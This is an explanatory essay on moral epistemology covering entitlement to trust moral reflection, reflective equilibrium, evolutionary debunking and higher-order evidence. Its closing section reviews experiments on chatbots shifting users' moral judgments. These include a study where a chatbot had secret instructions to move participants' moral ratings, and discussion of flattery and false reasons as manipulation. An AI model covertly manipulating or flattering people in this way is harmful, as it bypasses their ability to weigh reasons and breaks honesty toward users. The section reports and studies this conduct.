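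Moral reflection means forming and revising moral judgments by weighing cases, principles, reasons and feelings. In *Epistemology, Moral*, Sayre-McCord (2013) observes that people generally seem very confident of at least some of their moral opinions, and says that a central challenge is to understand what might ground this confidence. If people may trust their eyes and basic inferences without evidence that these are reliable, perhaps they may trust moral reflection without such evidence too.

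### Having to decide

Enoch and Schechter think it plausible that most adults use normative intuitions as a basic method. These are immediate impressions that something is good or bad, or that it is a reason for doing one thing rather than another. Applied to the woman, their argument is roughly as follows:

1. She is rationally required to deliberate about what to do.
2. She can deliberate successfully only if she has some way of finding out what she ought to do.
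3. Her only hope of finding this out is that her normative intuitions are at least reasonably reliable.
4. So she is *prima facie* justified in relying on them, or on some privileged group of them.

One might doubt step 2, since people can make up their minds without being right. Enoch and Schechter suggest that deliberation matters because it lets people live by what they think valuable instead of being "pulled and tugged by circumstances". Doing what one thinks best would have little value if one's judgment had no connection with what is best. Intuitions can sometimes be wrong, though, and Enoch and Schechter do not say how unreliable intuitions could be before deliberation stopped being worthwhile.

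The argument is about normative intuitions in general, not just moral ones. A selfish man also has to decide what to do, but he might consult only his intuitions about what is good for him. He may not even be relying on the moral view that other people's needs give him no reason to act, since he may never have considered the question. The argument therefore works best for people who already ask what they owe to others.

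Wright's entitlement of rational deliberation leads to a similar conclusion. In his symposium with Davies, Wright gave self-knowledge and regularities in nature as examples of what a sound decision presupposes. But a person could know all her own wishes and predict the result of every option without seeing that a friend's grief matters more than a taxi fare. It seems natural to add that she is also entitled to trust her ability to tell, at least roughly, what counts for and against an action.

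### What the judgment about the promise presupposes

Wright's two conditions for an entitlement of cognitive project give a more detailed test. The project is to find out, by reflecting, whether it would be wrong to break the promise. It has at least these presuppositions:

| The judgment presupposes that | She could check by | The check presupposes that |
|---|---|---|
| she remembers what she promised | rereading her messages to her brother | she reads them correctly |
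| she has understood what her friend needs | asking her friend | her friend answers honestly |
| her annoyance with her brother has not distorted her view | asking what she would think if she had promised someone else | she can tell whether the difference between the two people matters morally |
| she can tell which facts matter morally | comparing this case with others, or asking someone wise | she can tell which cases are alike, or who is wise |
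| the idea of an obligation makes sense | analysing it | the related ideas of a reason and a duty make sense |

Wright's theory does not entitle her to trust her memory of the promise if she is holding a phone with the messages on it, because the messages are more secure than her memory. It also does not entitle her to assume that she knows what her friend needs. Her ability to tell which facts matter morally is different. She meets the first condition if she has no particular reason to doubt that ability, and she seems to meet the second because every way of checking it relies on the same ability, or on someone else's.

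Her annoyance falls somewhere in between. She has a specific reason to worry about it, so she needs to check her verdict before she can trust it. Imagining that she had made the promise to a cousin she likes is a reasonable check, even though she has to rely on her moral sense to interpret the result.

### Trusting moral thinking without trusting a moral theory

If the woman has this entitlement, it lets her trust a capacity, but not a theory such as utilitarianism or even the principle that people should keep their promises. Those need support from reflection, and further reflection can take that support away. Kelley reaches a similar result by asking which beliefs people need to have any reason to deliberate. Someone who stopped believing that a friend's pain is a reason to help would still have plenty of reason to deliberate. Kelley allows that a few substantive beliefs might be indispensable,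 such as the belief that one should take the necessary means to one's ends, but most moral beliefs are not.

The entitlement doesn't establish moral realism either, just as trust in modal intuition didn't establish that Lewis's other worlds exist. A philosopher who believes in moral facts that are independent of anyone's attitudes could think about the promise in the same way as one who believes moral truths depend on our attitudes.

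However, some philosophers hold that nothing is right or wrong, and if they are correct, the woman's moral sense is never accurate. Her reasoning has the structure that Wright found in sceptical arguments: on reflection it seems permissible to break the promise (I); it is permissible (II); so there are moral truths (III). She has to take III for granted. Wright's entitlement of cognitive project does not cover claims about what exists, so she may need some other warrant for it. In a 1985 lecture, Wright suggested that some cornerstones might not state facts, in which case people could accept them without evidence. He no longer relied on this idea in 2004, but it would suit those who think that moral judgments express attitudes.

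### Four reasons for doubt

Moral reflection may have too many parts to be a basic method. The woman used memory, inference, imagination and emotion as well as intuition, and other methods can check several of these. A defender can reply that only the intuition that one thing matters more than another needs to be basic, because the other parts have their own warrants. This reply is good, but it means that nobody is entitled to trust a whole train of moral thought just because it contains moral intuitions. Someone can start from sound intuitions and then reason badly, or imagine another person's life wrongly. The objection is weaker against Wright, whose cognitive projects can use more than one basic method, as counting books uses both eyesight and memory.

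People also disagree about morality much more than they disagree about what is in front of them. The brother may think that promises to family come first. Some of these disagreements disappear when people agree about the facts, such as whether any taxis run at five in the morning, but others do not. A defender can say that disagreement counts against particular judgments and not against the capacity. When two people argue about the promise, they usually agree that promises, grief and expense all matter, and disagree about how much. But some disagreements go deeper, as they would with a community whose members feel certain that the suffering of outsiders doesn't matter at all. Enoch and Schechter could presumably say, as they did about people who use counter-induction, that this community is not justified because its method cannot succeed. But everyone can see when predictions fail, whereas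 this community will think that its deliberation is going well.

The problem of the missing diary arises here too, because nobody can compare a moral judgment with the moral facts except by making another moral judgment. The same was true of the villagers' dreams about the dead, although people can do without those dreams and cannot do without deciding how to act. Moral reflection can also fail some tests. If the woman gives opposite verdicts on exactly the same case on Monday and Tuesday, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows which. If her verdicts depend on whether she has had lunch, she has a reason to distrust them. Passing such tests has some value, although a person could pass them all and still be consistently wrong.

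The fourth reason for doubt is that people might be able to manage without moral reflection. The woman could ask which option she wants more, or what people in her town normally do. Enoch and Schechter's argument requires that nobody could deliberate successfully if normative intuitions were ineffective, but these seem to be two ways to deliberate without them.

A defender can answer that desires often conflict. The woman wants to comfort her friend, to keep her word and to stay in bed, and she may wonder which desire she should act on. Custom may not cover her case, and when it does, she can still ask whether the custom is good. But a person who never asked these questions could lead an orderly life. She would be missing out only if some answers are better than others and reflection helps people find them. So the reply shows that anyone who wants to act well has nothing better to use than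 moral reflection but, like the other arguments from indispensability, it does not show that such reflection leads to the truth.

### Reflective equilibrium

People can use some of their moral judgments to correct others, even without an independent test. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls called the goal of this process *reflective equilibrium*, a state in which a person's judgments about cases and her general principles support one another. He took the idea from Nelson Goodman, who had described how people adjust rules of inference and particular inferences to each other.

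The process starts with *considered judgments*, those that a person makes when she is confident and calm, and has nothing to gain from the answer. The woman might then proceed as follows:

1. She judges that she may break her promise in order to comfort her friend.
2. She looks for a principle that explains this judgment, and tries "One may break a promise whenever this does more good than keeping it."
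3. She tests the principle on another case. A dying man gives her some money, and she promises to pass it on to his nephew, who is already comfortable. Nobody else knows, and a hospital could make better use of it. The principle permits her to give the money to the hospital, but she thinks that this would be wrong.
4. She changes the principle to "One may break a promise to meet an urgent need, if one can make it up to the other person."
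5. She realises that this also covers promises to small children, which she has always broken whenever it suited her. She finds the principle more convincing than her habit, so she gives up the habit.

The person revises a principle because of a judgment at step 4 and does the reverse at step 5. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, which Norman Daniels did much to explain, the person also considers rival moral theories, the arguments for them, and relevant facts about people and societies.

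Critics say that this kind of moral reflection only tidies the judgments a person started with. The American philosopher Richard Brandt complained in 1979 that it amounts to reshuffling moral prejudices. If a slave-owner begins with the judgment that slaves count for less than other people, he can find principles to match. He may end up with a more consistent defence of slavery, but that consistency doesn't make his starting judgment true. Brandt wanted some reason to give the starting judgments any credibility.

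One reply is that the wide version also requires the slave-owner to consider the arguments of abolitionists, explain what he thinks makes slaves count for less, and face the evidence that they do not differ from him in that way. This may change his mind, but nothing guarantees that it will.

Another reply uses entitlement. If people are entitled to trust their moral sense, then their considered judgments have some credibility from the beginning, which is what Brandt said was missing. How much the process then helps depends on how good the starting judgments are. Suppose a person considers three cases that an accurate principle tells her to decide in the same way. She judges each one separately and lets the majority correct the odd one out. If each judgment has a 70% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right is

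0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

If each judgment has only a 40% chance of being right, the same calculation gives 0.352, so making her judgments agree makes them less reliable here, although it made them more reliable in the other case. The errors may well not be independent either, since someone who grew up in a slave-owning family will probably make the same mistake in all three cases. The charge that reflective equilibrium only makes judgments consistent is therefore not quite fair, but the process improves them only if enough of them are right to begin with, which an entitlement permits people to trust but does not guarantee.

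### Killing as a moral hinge

Perhaps some moral judgments are so secure that they do not need to go through this process. Pleasants (2015), in *If Killing Isn't Wrong, Then Nothing Is*, extends Wittgenstein's remarks on certainty to morality. His main example of a *basic moral certainty* is that killing an innocent person who threatens nobody is wrong without some special justification or excuse. He thinks that outside philosophy nobody could sensibly assert this, doubt it or give reasons for it. For example, if a dinner guest suddenly announced that it is wrong to kill people, the others would wonder what was the matter with him.

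Pleasants finds it equally odd when philosophers try to explain why killing is wrong. Don Marquis says it deprives the victim of a valuable future, and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Franklin Miller say it causes universal and irreversible disability. Pleasants accepts that killing has these effects, but reports that audiences usually laugh when he reads such explanations aloud. He takes the laughter as a sign that the explanations disturb a basic certainty, but audiences may laugh only because the explanations sound feeble next to the horror of murder. An explanation can also be useful to people who are certain that murder is wrong but unsure about animals or, as in the abortion debate Marquis was addressing, foetuses.

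Steffan Rummens objects that moral and empirical certainties differ. A murderer can break a moral rule he accepts, but someone who is certain that people have no wings cannot defy that certainty by flying out of a window. Pleasants replies that moral certainty is about what people should not do, not what they cannot do, so a murderer can still be certain that killing is wrong. He adds that people are certain that every human head contains a brain largely because everyone around them is, not because the physical world forces them to be.

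Robert Brice objects that societies disagree about who counts as innocent, or even as a person. Many have practised slavery or genocide. Pleasants thinks all societies share the basic certainty but allow different exceptions. In his view, Germans under the Nazis learned to regard whole groups as dangerous and not as persons, while remaining certain that killing anyone else was wrong. He points out that Himmler and Eichmann reacted with physical revulsion when they saw mass killings they believed were justified. Similarly, people in slave-owning societies could see that slaves suffered, but regarded slavery as natural and inevitable.

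This defence makes the certainty more widespread but less useful. If a person can be certain that killing is wrong and also help to run a death camp, the certainty does not settle who must not be killed. That depends on which exceptions people allow, and Pleasants says they learn these from their society. Fairhurst (2019), in *Problems in Pleasants' Wittgensteinian Idea of Basic Moral Certainties*, also rejects Pleasants' replies to Brice and Rummens. Euthanasia is an awkward case for Pleasants, because a doctor whose patient is in agony and begs to die can seriously doubt whether killing this innocent person would be wrong. Even if euthanasia is called another exception, the doctor is weighing reasons, which is not how people treat a hinge.

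According to *Why Natural Moral Certainties Exist*, a reply to Fairhurst, Pleasants holds that no reasonable moral agent can doubt these certainties. This claim would be trivial if doubting them were enough to make someone unreasonable. Manhire, in *Is the wrongness of murder a universal moral hinge?*, sees a tension in treating a moral certainty both as a proposition beyond doubt and as something that shows only in how people act. The second description seems to fit better, since most people would recoil from killing someone even if they had never put the principle into words. But then it is less clear what they are certain of, and whether they could use that certainty to correct their other judgments.

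### Street's challenge and Vavova's distinction

Pleasants thinks that people's certainty about killing is something like an innate disposition, and reflects the needs of vulnerable, social animals. This may explain why the certainty is so widespread, but it also raises doubts about whether to trust it. In 2006 the American philosopher Sharon Street argued that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* recounts Darwin's speculation that if humans had evolved like hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Street adds that if we had evolved like lions, males would feel that they ought to kill other males' offspring.

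Street directs her challenge at realists, who hold that moral truths do not depend on what anyone values. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Natural selection has strongly influenced our basic moral tendencies, such as the tendency to put our own children before strangers, and our more sophisticated views rest on these.
2. Natural selection favours tendencies that help creatures to reproduce, whether or not they fit the moral truth.
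3. So this history gives us no good reason to think that our moral beliefs are true.
4. So we should not keep them.

Derek Parfit replied that evolution led us to believe that pain is bad and that we should care for our children, and that these beliefs are true. Street thinks this reply begs the question, because it relies on the beliefs that the challenge has put in doubt. She compares evolution to a hypnotist who makes someone believe that Hayes was the twentieth president of the United States. If that person found out about the hypnosis, they could not defend the belief by insisting that Hayes was the twentieth president.

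Vavova separates two principles that could take Street from step 3 to step 4:

- *Missing support*: If you have no good reason, independent of the beliefs in question, to think that a belief is true, you should give it up.
- *Evidence of error*: If you have good reason to think that a belief is mistaken, you should give it up.

Vavova objects that the principle about missing support would undermine far more than morality. As Alston argued, perception has no independent support either, so people would also have to give up their scientific beliefs, including the theory of evolution. This problem does not depend on any discovery in biology. Someone who accepts entitlements has already rejected the principle, so for them moral intuition does not lose its entitlement because it lacks independent support.

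Evidence of error would be more serious, but it is hard to see how evolution provides it. To show that the moral beliefs that helped our ancestors reproduce are false, we need some idea of which moral beliefs are true. If we may use our own moral beliefs to judge this, many of those that evolution favoured, such as the belief that pain is bad, look correct. If we may not use any, we cannot tell whether evolution led us towards the truth or away from it.

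We can sometimes tell where our moral judgment is likely to be wrong. People probably evolved to care less about those outside their own group. Many also believe, on reflection, that a stranger's pain is as bad as a neighbour's. The evolutionary history and this belief together give them reason to think that they neglect strangers, and to correct for it. Vavova, in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, puts the point as a dilemma: either we have no reason to worry about our moral beliefs, or we have one but can correct ourselves.

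A defender of Street can reply that people sometimes have evidence that they are wrong without knowing anything about the right answer. Suppose a woman learns that her belief about the number of coins in a sealed jar came from drawing one of 100 balls numbered 1 to 100. She should think she is almost certainly wrong, even though she has no idea how many coins there are. Street similarly argues that there are infinitely many coherent systems of values, so it would be a striking coincidence if ours were the correct one.

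This works for the jar because the woman has no reason to think one number more likely than another. To apply it to morality, we would have to start by treating "cruelty is good" as being as likely as "cruelty is bad". And if we set aside all our moral beliefs to make this seem fair, a sceptic can ask us to set aside our other beliefs too, because, as Vavova notes, there are infinitely many coherent sets of beliefs about everything else as well.

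Moral intuition still differs from perception. Once we trust our senses, we can explain why natural selection made them fairly accurate, since animals that misjudge the edge of a cliff are less likely to survive. Realists have no equally simple explanation of why selection would favour true moral beliefs. Trust in perception therefore gets some support from what perception helps us discover, even if that support is circular, while trust in moral intuition gets less. This seems a good reason to be less confident in moral intuition than in perception, but not to abandon moral reflection.

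Vavova agrees with Street that learning about the hypnotist should undermine the belief about Hayes, but she thinks this is because the hypnotised person has evidence of error, not because the belief lacks independent support. That person knows that hypnotists rarely try to teach history, and can open a book the hypnotist has not touched and find that Hayes was the nineteenth president.

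## How evidence about one's own thinking defeats trust in it

The person who finds out about the hypnotist has good reason to stop believing that Hayes was the twentieth American president, even though they have learned only about their own mind, not about presidents. Philosophers call evidence about how well one's own thinking is working *higher-order evidence*. If people may trust their thinking without evidence that it is reliable, we need to know what happens to that trust when they get evidence that it is unreliable.

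### The pilot and the drugged coffee

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a pilot, Aisha, who correctly calculates from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that her altitude puts her at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving people feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do such calculations at this altitude get the right answer only half the time.

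Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, imagines a man who volunteers for an experiment on a drug. The drug makes 80% of people almost always get logic puzzles wrong, though they notice nothing and defend absurd answers with great confidence. The other 20% are immune. The man drinks a coffee, and the experimenters ask him, for practice, what follows if all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull. He correctly answers that Ferdinand is not a bull. They then tell him that the drug was in the coffee.

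Most people think that Aisha and the volunteer should become less confident, even if Aisha's mind is clear and the volunteer is immune to the drug. Christensen supports this by asking whether the volunteer could reasonably bet heavily on his answer. He also imagines that the question was about the right dose for a critically ill patient. It would be wrong for the volunteer to write the prescription without asking someone else to check it, because the news about the drug should make him less sure of his answer.

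This is puzzling because the volunteer's premises are not in doubt, and they entail that Ferdinand is not a bull. No further evidence can change that. Most defeaters, by contrast, change what the evidence supports. Suppose a juror has seen a video that seems to show a man called Jocko boasting about a murder. If she learns that Jocko has an identical twin, her evidence no longer shows that he is guilty, and she can work this out with her reasoning intact. But if she learns that someone has slipped her a drug that distorts people's judgments about explanations, the video still supports Jocko's guilt as strongly as before, but she can't trust herself to tell what it supports. Christensen says that she has to *bracket* her reasons, or set them aside at least partly, even though they may be excellent.

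Higher-order evidence also affects some people and not others. A friend who drank no coffee can know all about the drug and remain certain that Ferdinand is not a bull. It can also affect the same person differently on different days. On Sunday, a scientist is confident that if tomorrow's experiment gives a certain result, her theory is true. She thinks this would hold even if someone drugged her at breakfast, since the drug would not change what the result shows. But if she gets the result on Monday and learns that she has taken the drug, she should not be confident of the theory. By contrast, she should think on both days that a result from a faulty instrument would not support her theory.

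### Matching confidence to reliability

The *Calibration Rule*, which Roger White discussed in 2009, says how far confidence should fall. When someone draws a conclusion from evidence, her confidence in it should equal the reliability she would have expected of herself beforehand. Aisha should therefore be 50% confident that she has enough fuel. If immune people always solve the puzzle and the others never do, the volunteer's expected reliability is

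0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2,

so he should be 20% confident of his answer. In effect, the rule tells people to treat their own minds as the owner of Barnett's barometer treats its readings.

The word "beforehand" matters because the volunteer could otherwise argue, "Ferdinand is not a bull; that is what I answered; the drug makes people answer wrongly; so I must be immune." If he could rely on his answer, this would be a strong argument, since almost everyone who solves the puzzle after drinking the coffee is immune. But people who gave absurd answers could argue the same way. Christensen points out that the argument is not circular in the usual senses, since it doesn't have the volunteer's immunity as a premise, and the rules of logic it uses are reliable whether or not he is immune. To exclude it, we need a separate requirement, often called *Independence*, that a person assess her reliability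 without relying on the reasoning in question.

The same requirement applies to some disagreements. Suppose two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill, and one calculates that each owes $43 while the other calculates $45. The first cannot reasonably dismiss the second's answer as a mistake just because it isn't $43.

The Calibration Rule needs some refinement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an estimate of reliability has to take account of how common each answer is. Suppose 95% of the planes on Aisha's route carry enough fuel. If her calculation is no better than tossing a coin, it tells her nothing, so she should be 95% confident that she has enough, as she was before she did it. (This may still not be good enough for crossing the Pacific.)

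It is also hard to say exactly what a person should set aside. Aisha can't ignore everything on her instrument panel, because she needs the altimeter to find out that she is at risk. Thomas Kelly objects that setting one's evidence aside makes it too easy to be rational. Suppose a second pilot at the same altitude reaches the same conclusion after confusing gallons with litres. Under the rule, both pilots should adopt the same confidence, despite the second pilot's blunder. Christensen replies that we can still call Aisha more rational, because only she got every step right.

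People disagree about how much confidence the volunteer should lose. Christensen reports that some find it obvious that he should be no more than 20% confident, some feel just as strongly that he should remain fully confident, and others choose something in between.

### The case for standing by sound reasoning

The philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues that higher-order evidence does not defeat sound reasoning at all. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her argument, it starts from a plausible rule such as "Believe what your evidence entails." If Aisha's evidence entails that she has enough fuel, it still does so after she learns about hypoxia. If she should nevertheless suspend judgment, then rationality requires her to break one of its own rules. There are several ways to try to avoid this:

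- We could add an exception: "unless you have evidence that your reasoning is impaired." But someone could also get evidence that she is bad at applying this longer rule, so it would need an exception too, and so on.
- We could rank the rules and let the higher ones override the lower. But evidence could cast doubt on a person's use of the higher rules as well.
- We could imagine one enormous rule that gives the right response to every possible situation. Nobody could grasp such a rule. And if no evidence could ever defeat it, we might as well have said the same about the simple rule we started with.

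Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that Aisha should continue to believe she has enough fuel. But Aisha should also take the evidence about hypoxia seriously, and so believe that her calculation may well be wrong about what the gauges support. She would then have a belief while thinking that it is probably irrational, which philosophers call *epistemic akrasia*.

Sophie Horowitz objects that if this is rational once, it should be rational many times. After ten flights Aisha could reason, "Each time I concluded that I had enough fuel, and each time I did have enough, so I am evidently immune to hypoxia." She would be making Roxanne's mistake, but about her own reasoning instead of a fuel gauge.

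Michael Titelbaum agrees that akrasia is irrational but doesn't infer that sound reasoners should give up their conclusions. He argues that a rational person cannot be mistaken about what rationality requires in her situation, although she may be unsure what her situation is. If he is right, the volunteer who sees that a conclusion follows from the premises cannot rationally be persuaded that believing it would be irrational. Critics find views of this kind dogmatic because they seem to permit a pilot to dismiss the risk of hypoxia and fly a plane full of passengers to Hawaii.

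Titelbaum's assumption about akrasia is also open to doubt. Suppose a woman is looking at an unmarked clock whose only hand, a minute hand, jumps from one minute to the next. It is at 20 minutes past, but she can't quite distinguish this from 19 or 21. She should be more confident of 20 than of 19 or 21, but not certain. But she can work out that if the hand is at 19 or 21, she ought to be less confident of 20 than she is. So her confidence in 20 is not too low and may be too high, yet it seems to be just what it should be. Christensen (2016), in *Disagreement, Drugs, etc*, also finds that the most promising way to accommodate higher-order evidence makes akrasia more common than people suppose, and suggests that this may not be bad.

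Christensen accepts Lasonen-Aarnio's point that people who respond to higher-order evidence fall short of an ideal. He compares this with breaking a promise to relieve someone's suffering. Breaking the promise may be the best thing to do, but it still sacrifices something good. Similarly, Aisha should reduce her confidence, although it is regrettable that she cannot believe what her evidence supports.

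Miriam Schoenfield's distinction between the best plan to follow and the best plan to make helps explain why both sides seem right. If someone needs to leave home at 10:30 but always runs late, the best plan to follow is to leave at 10:30, but the best plan to make is to leave at 10. Suppose a thousand people take Christensen's drug. "Be confident if you have reasoned correctly" would be an excellent plan for them to follow. But if they all make that plan, about 800 will be confident of a wrong answer, because they will think they have reasoned correctly. A plan to be 20% confident would serve them better. Lasonen-Aarnio may therefore be right about what the volunteer's evidence supports, but a person deciding how far to trust her own thinking needs a plan she can carry out while she may be impaired. Lasonen-Aarnio later allowed that we can criticise Aisha for a bad disposition, since people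 who ignore such warnings will usually go wrong.

### When the doubt covers the faculty that assesses it

To apply the Calibration Rule, Aisha has to read the altimeter, remember the statistics about pilots and draw a conclusion. If she is hypoxic, she may do any of these badly too. So it seems she should distrust her reasons for distrusting herself, and then distrust her reasons for that.

A similar regress can affect the principle that higher-order evidence defeats belief. Suppose someone gets evidence that he was reasoning badly when he accepted this principle. According to the principle, he should give it up. But then he no longer has that reason for giving it up, so he should accept it again, and so on. Adam Elga avoids this regress by exempting such principles from doubt. Christensen thinks people should go on following the principle even when they reasonably doubt it, so here too he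 accepts akrasia.

Aisha's second doubt does not restore her original confidence, just as wondering whether you are too drunk to judge your fitness to drive is no reason to drive. Both the calculation and the doubt came from a mind that may be short of oxygen, so she needs a check that doesn't depend on her brain at that altitude, such as radioing someone on the ground to do the calculation. Repeating it herself will not help, because if each attempt is no better than a coin toss, she will learn nothing from a hundred of them. This fits Barnett's view that a source whose reliability is in question can't provide evidence of its own reliability or of anything else.

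If a person has reason to doubt all her thinking at once, she has no way to check it, but she also can't reason to the conclusion that she should doubt it. Some philosophers infer that evidence can never undermine all of a person's thinking. But doubts vary in scope. If evidence can undermine her arithmetic, then her arithmetic and memory, then most of her thinking, it would be odd for it to lose all force when it applies to the rest as well.

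Christensen describes a narrower but uncomfortable case. A credible psychologist tells a man that he underestimates the intelligence of people with certain accents. She adds that he will be unable to stop forming such judgments and that any attempt to compensate will fail. It may then be rational for him to believe these judgments are wrong even as he keeps making them. He could still act on that belief, for example by letting someone else conduct job interviews.

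### Beliefs that come from upbringing or chance

Learning that their upbringing influenced their beliefs can also unsettle people, although growing up in a particular community doesn't usually impair reasoning the way drugs do. A devout woman may realise that she would have had a different religion if she had grown up elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites White and Vavova among the philosophers who have discussed such *irrelevant influences* on belief.

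The fact that a different upbringing would have led to a different belief can't be enough to defeat trust in a belief. The woman can still trust her belief that the earth is round, though in some communities she would not have learned it. Vavova and Christensen both argue that we should ask whether she has good independent reason to think she is mistaken. If she instead had to give up every belief she had no independent reason to trust, she would end up a sceptic, as we saw with missing support.

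Sometimes the cause of a belief is a reason to doubt it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen accepted a distinction between truths that depend only on the meanings of words and truths that depend on facts. He believed this was largely because he had studied at Oxford rather than Harvard, where students tended to reject the distinction. Suppose a student chooses between two such departments by tossing a coin. They teach the same arguments and are equally good, but one is wrong about the distinction. If she sets aside her own view of the arguments, she has a 50% chance of having chosen the department that is right.

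Chance undermines a belief when it decides between sources that seem equally good to someone who sets that belief aside. If she had instead tossed a coin to decide whether to read an encyclopedia or a novel, she would have learned some chemistry by luck, but she would have no reason to doubt it. She can tell that encyclopedias are better than novels for learning chemistry without relying on what she read in the encyclopedia.

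The devout woman may be in the student's position if other communities contain equally thoughtful people whose religions conflict with hers. Elga thinks that such doubts can affect particular religious or moral beliefs but not all of them at once. If a person sets aside all her moral beliefs, for instance, she has too little left to judge whether they are reliable. This is a good reply to someone who wants to discredit morality as a whole, but it is a less convincing defence of one religion or moral outlook, since it implies that a person's beliefs are safer when more of them come from the same doubtful source.

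### How much doubt ends an entitlement

Someone who learns that they are probably impaired should stop trusting their own reasoning. How they should respond to a weaker suspicion is less clear, and Wright's contribution to his symposium with Davies suggests three answers.

Suppose a woman owns a bakery with a partner. Money has gone missing, and she concludes from his recent behavior that he took it. Then she reads the leaflet for the new hay-fever tablets she is taking. It warns that one in five people who take them become bad at judging other people for the rest of the day and don't notice anything wrong. Her conclusion relies on her judgment of people working normally, and she now has reason to think there is a 20% chance that it isn't.

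| What ends her right to trust her judgment? | Does the leaflet end it? | What may she believe? |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reason to believe that her judgment is not working | No, because it is probably working | That her partner took the money |
| A specific reason for misgiving | Yes, until she can show that the tablets have not affected her | Only what she has reason to believe given that risk |
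| Any doubt | Yes, if it makes her doubt herself | Nothing that depends on her judgment, while the doubt lasts |

The first answer, which comes from Wright's official definition of an entitlement, is too permissive on its own. If the leaflet had said that 49% of people were affected, she would still lack sufficient reason to believe that she was one of them, so by that definition she could trust her judgment without reservation. That would be strange, because her judgment would be only slightly more likely than not to be working.

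Wright's definition also requires that any attempt to justify the presupposition would rely on things no more secure than the presupposition itself. Before she read the leaflet, her judgment of people may have been as secure as anything she could check it against. Now she could think again tomorrow or ask a friend who takes no tablets, and both seem more secure than her judgment this afternoon. She therefore loses her entitlement because she fails this condition, although she satisfies the first. But she would still meet this condition if she had no better check, for example if the same drug had got into the town's water and might have affected everybody permanently.

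The second answer comes from Wright's discussion of counting books, where he says that a warrant is no stronger than one's warrant for any presupposition that one has a specific reason to doubt. He later adds that people may take their basic faculties to be working where there is "no specific reason to think otherwise." The leaflet is a specific reason, whereas the mere thought that anyone's judgment might fail is not. This answer also allows suspicion to have a gradual effect. Suppose the woman's judgments of this kind are right 90% of the time when she is well and 50% of the time when the tablets affect her. The Calibration Rule then gives

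0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82.

Her confidence should fall from 90% to 82%. At 82%, she may be confident enough to start locking the till but not to accuse her partner of theft.

The third answer comes from Wright's claim that trust is an attitude that "excludes doubt." Wright's argument is about people who are agnostic or sceptical about whether their faculties are working, which someone who is 99% sure that her eyes are working is not. If any uncertainty at all counted as doubt, hardly anyone who had thought about the subject could trust her own eyes. Having a right to trust something is also different from actually trusting it. A careless woman who reads the leaflet and doesn't worry still trusts her judgment but has lost the right to do so. An anxious woman might doubt herself without having taken any tablets. She still has the right to trust her judgment, but while her doubt lasts she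 is not using it and cannot rationally be confident of her conclusion.

The second answer therefore seems the best guide to when a person loses the right to unreserved trust, but it is harder to apply when she has to act at once. In his account of deliberation, Wright says that an agent may trust a presupposition if she has no reason to think it fails in her situation. If she does have such a reason, she has to regard herself as unable, at least for now, to decide rationally. But if the bakery's bank needs to know by five o'clock whether to block her partner's card, doing nothing is also a decision. She can at least choose an option she can reverse, by blocking the card today and unblocking it tomorrow if she changes her mind.

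Burge's conditions do not settle how strong a reason for doubt must be to end a person's entitlement to a belief. He says that people are entitled to their perceptual beliefs unless they have reason to doubt them, and to believe what others tell them unless they have stronger reasons not to. The leaflet might end the woman's entitlement to her judgment of her partner if the first condition applied to it, but might not if the second did, since a 20% risk may be a weaker reason than those she has for her conclusion.

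Enoch and Schechter also leave this open, since they set out to explain only *prima facie* justification. But they distinguish considerations that outweigh a justification from considerations that show there never was one. The leaflet at most outweighs the woman's justification, because people need to judge one another's honesty however unreliable her judgment may be today. Reichenbach's blind man is in a similar position if a stranger tells him that the trail probably ends at a precipice. He may still have to follow it if there is no other way out of the mountains, but he should no longer expect to get home.

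## What experiments show about AI systems changing people's judgments

The baker could read in her leaflet how often the tablets impair people's judgment, but nobody can give a comparable figure for conversations with an AI system. The closest evidence comes from experiments, most of them since 2023, in which people talk to a chatbot or write with its help. Researchers then compare the participants' opinions with the ones they held before, or with those of people who had a different conversation.

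A change of opinion does not show that anything went wrong. Suppose the woman who promised to drive her brother to the airport asks a chatbot whether she may break her promise. The reply might affect her in several ways:

- It mentions that taxis run at five in the morning. She checks this, sees why it matters, and changes her mind.
- It contains only the verdict that she may break the promise. She accepts this because she thinks chatbots are good at such questions.
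- It lists fifteen reasons, all on the same side and several of them false.
- It praises her for being so caring, and she stops worrying about her brother.

If she changes her mind because of the taxis, this is *persuasion by reasons*, since the fact bears on her question and she can assess it herself. If she accepts the chatbot's verdict without assessing the reasons, she is *deferring* to it. Deferring can be sensible when a source is reliable, though many philosophers think people should not settle moral questions this way. Giving her false reasons or flattering her is *manipulation*, because false reasons misuse her ability to weigh reasons and flattery bypasses it. Some people call this manipulation only if someone intended the effect, but her judgment suffers either way. Researchers who measure only whether opinions changed cannot distinguish between persuasion by reasons, deference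 and manipulation.

### Moral judgments

In an early experiment, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, found that ChatGPT gave inconsistent moral advice and that people's judgments followed it even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Participants judged whether to sacrifice one person to save others, a choice few people ever face, and they read ready-made advice instead of having a conversation.

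*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies, with 1,925 people in total, which found that ChatGPT's advice affected decisions about as much as an expert's. The advice did not affect every decision, and decisions based on negative emotions were particularly resistant to it.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the person had rated an act above 5, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. On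 average, ratings above 5 fell by about half a point and ratings below 5 rose by about one and a quarter points, while ratings of the four acts discussed with the second chatbot stayed the same.

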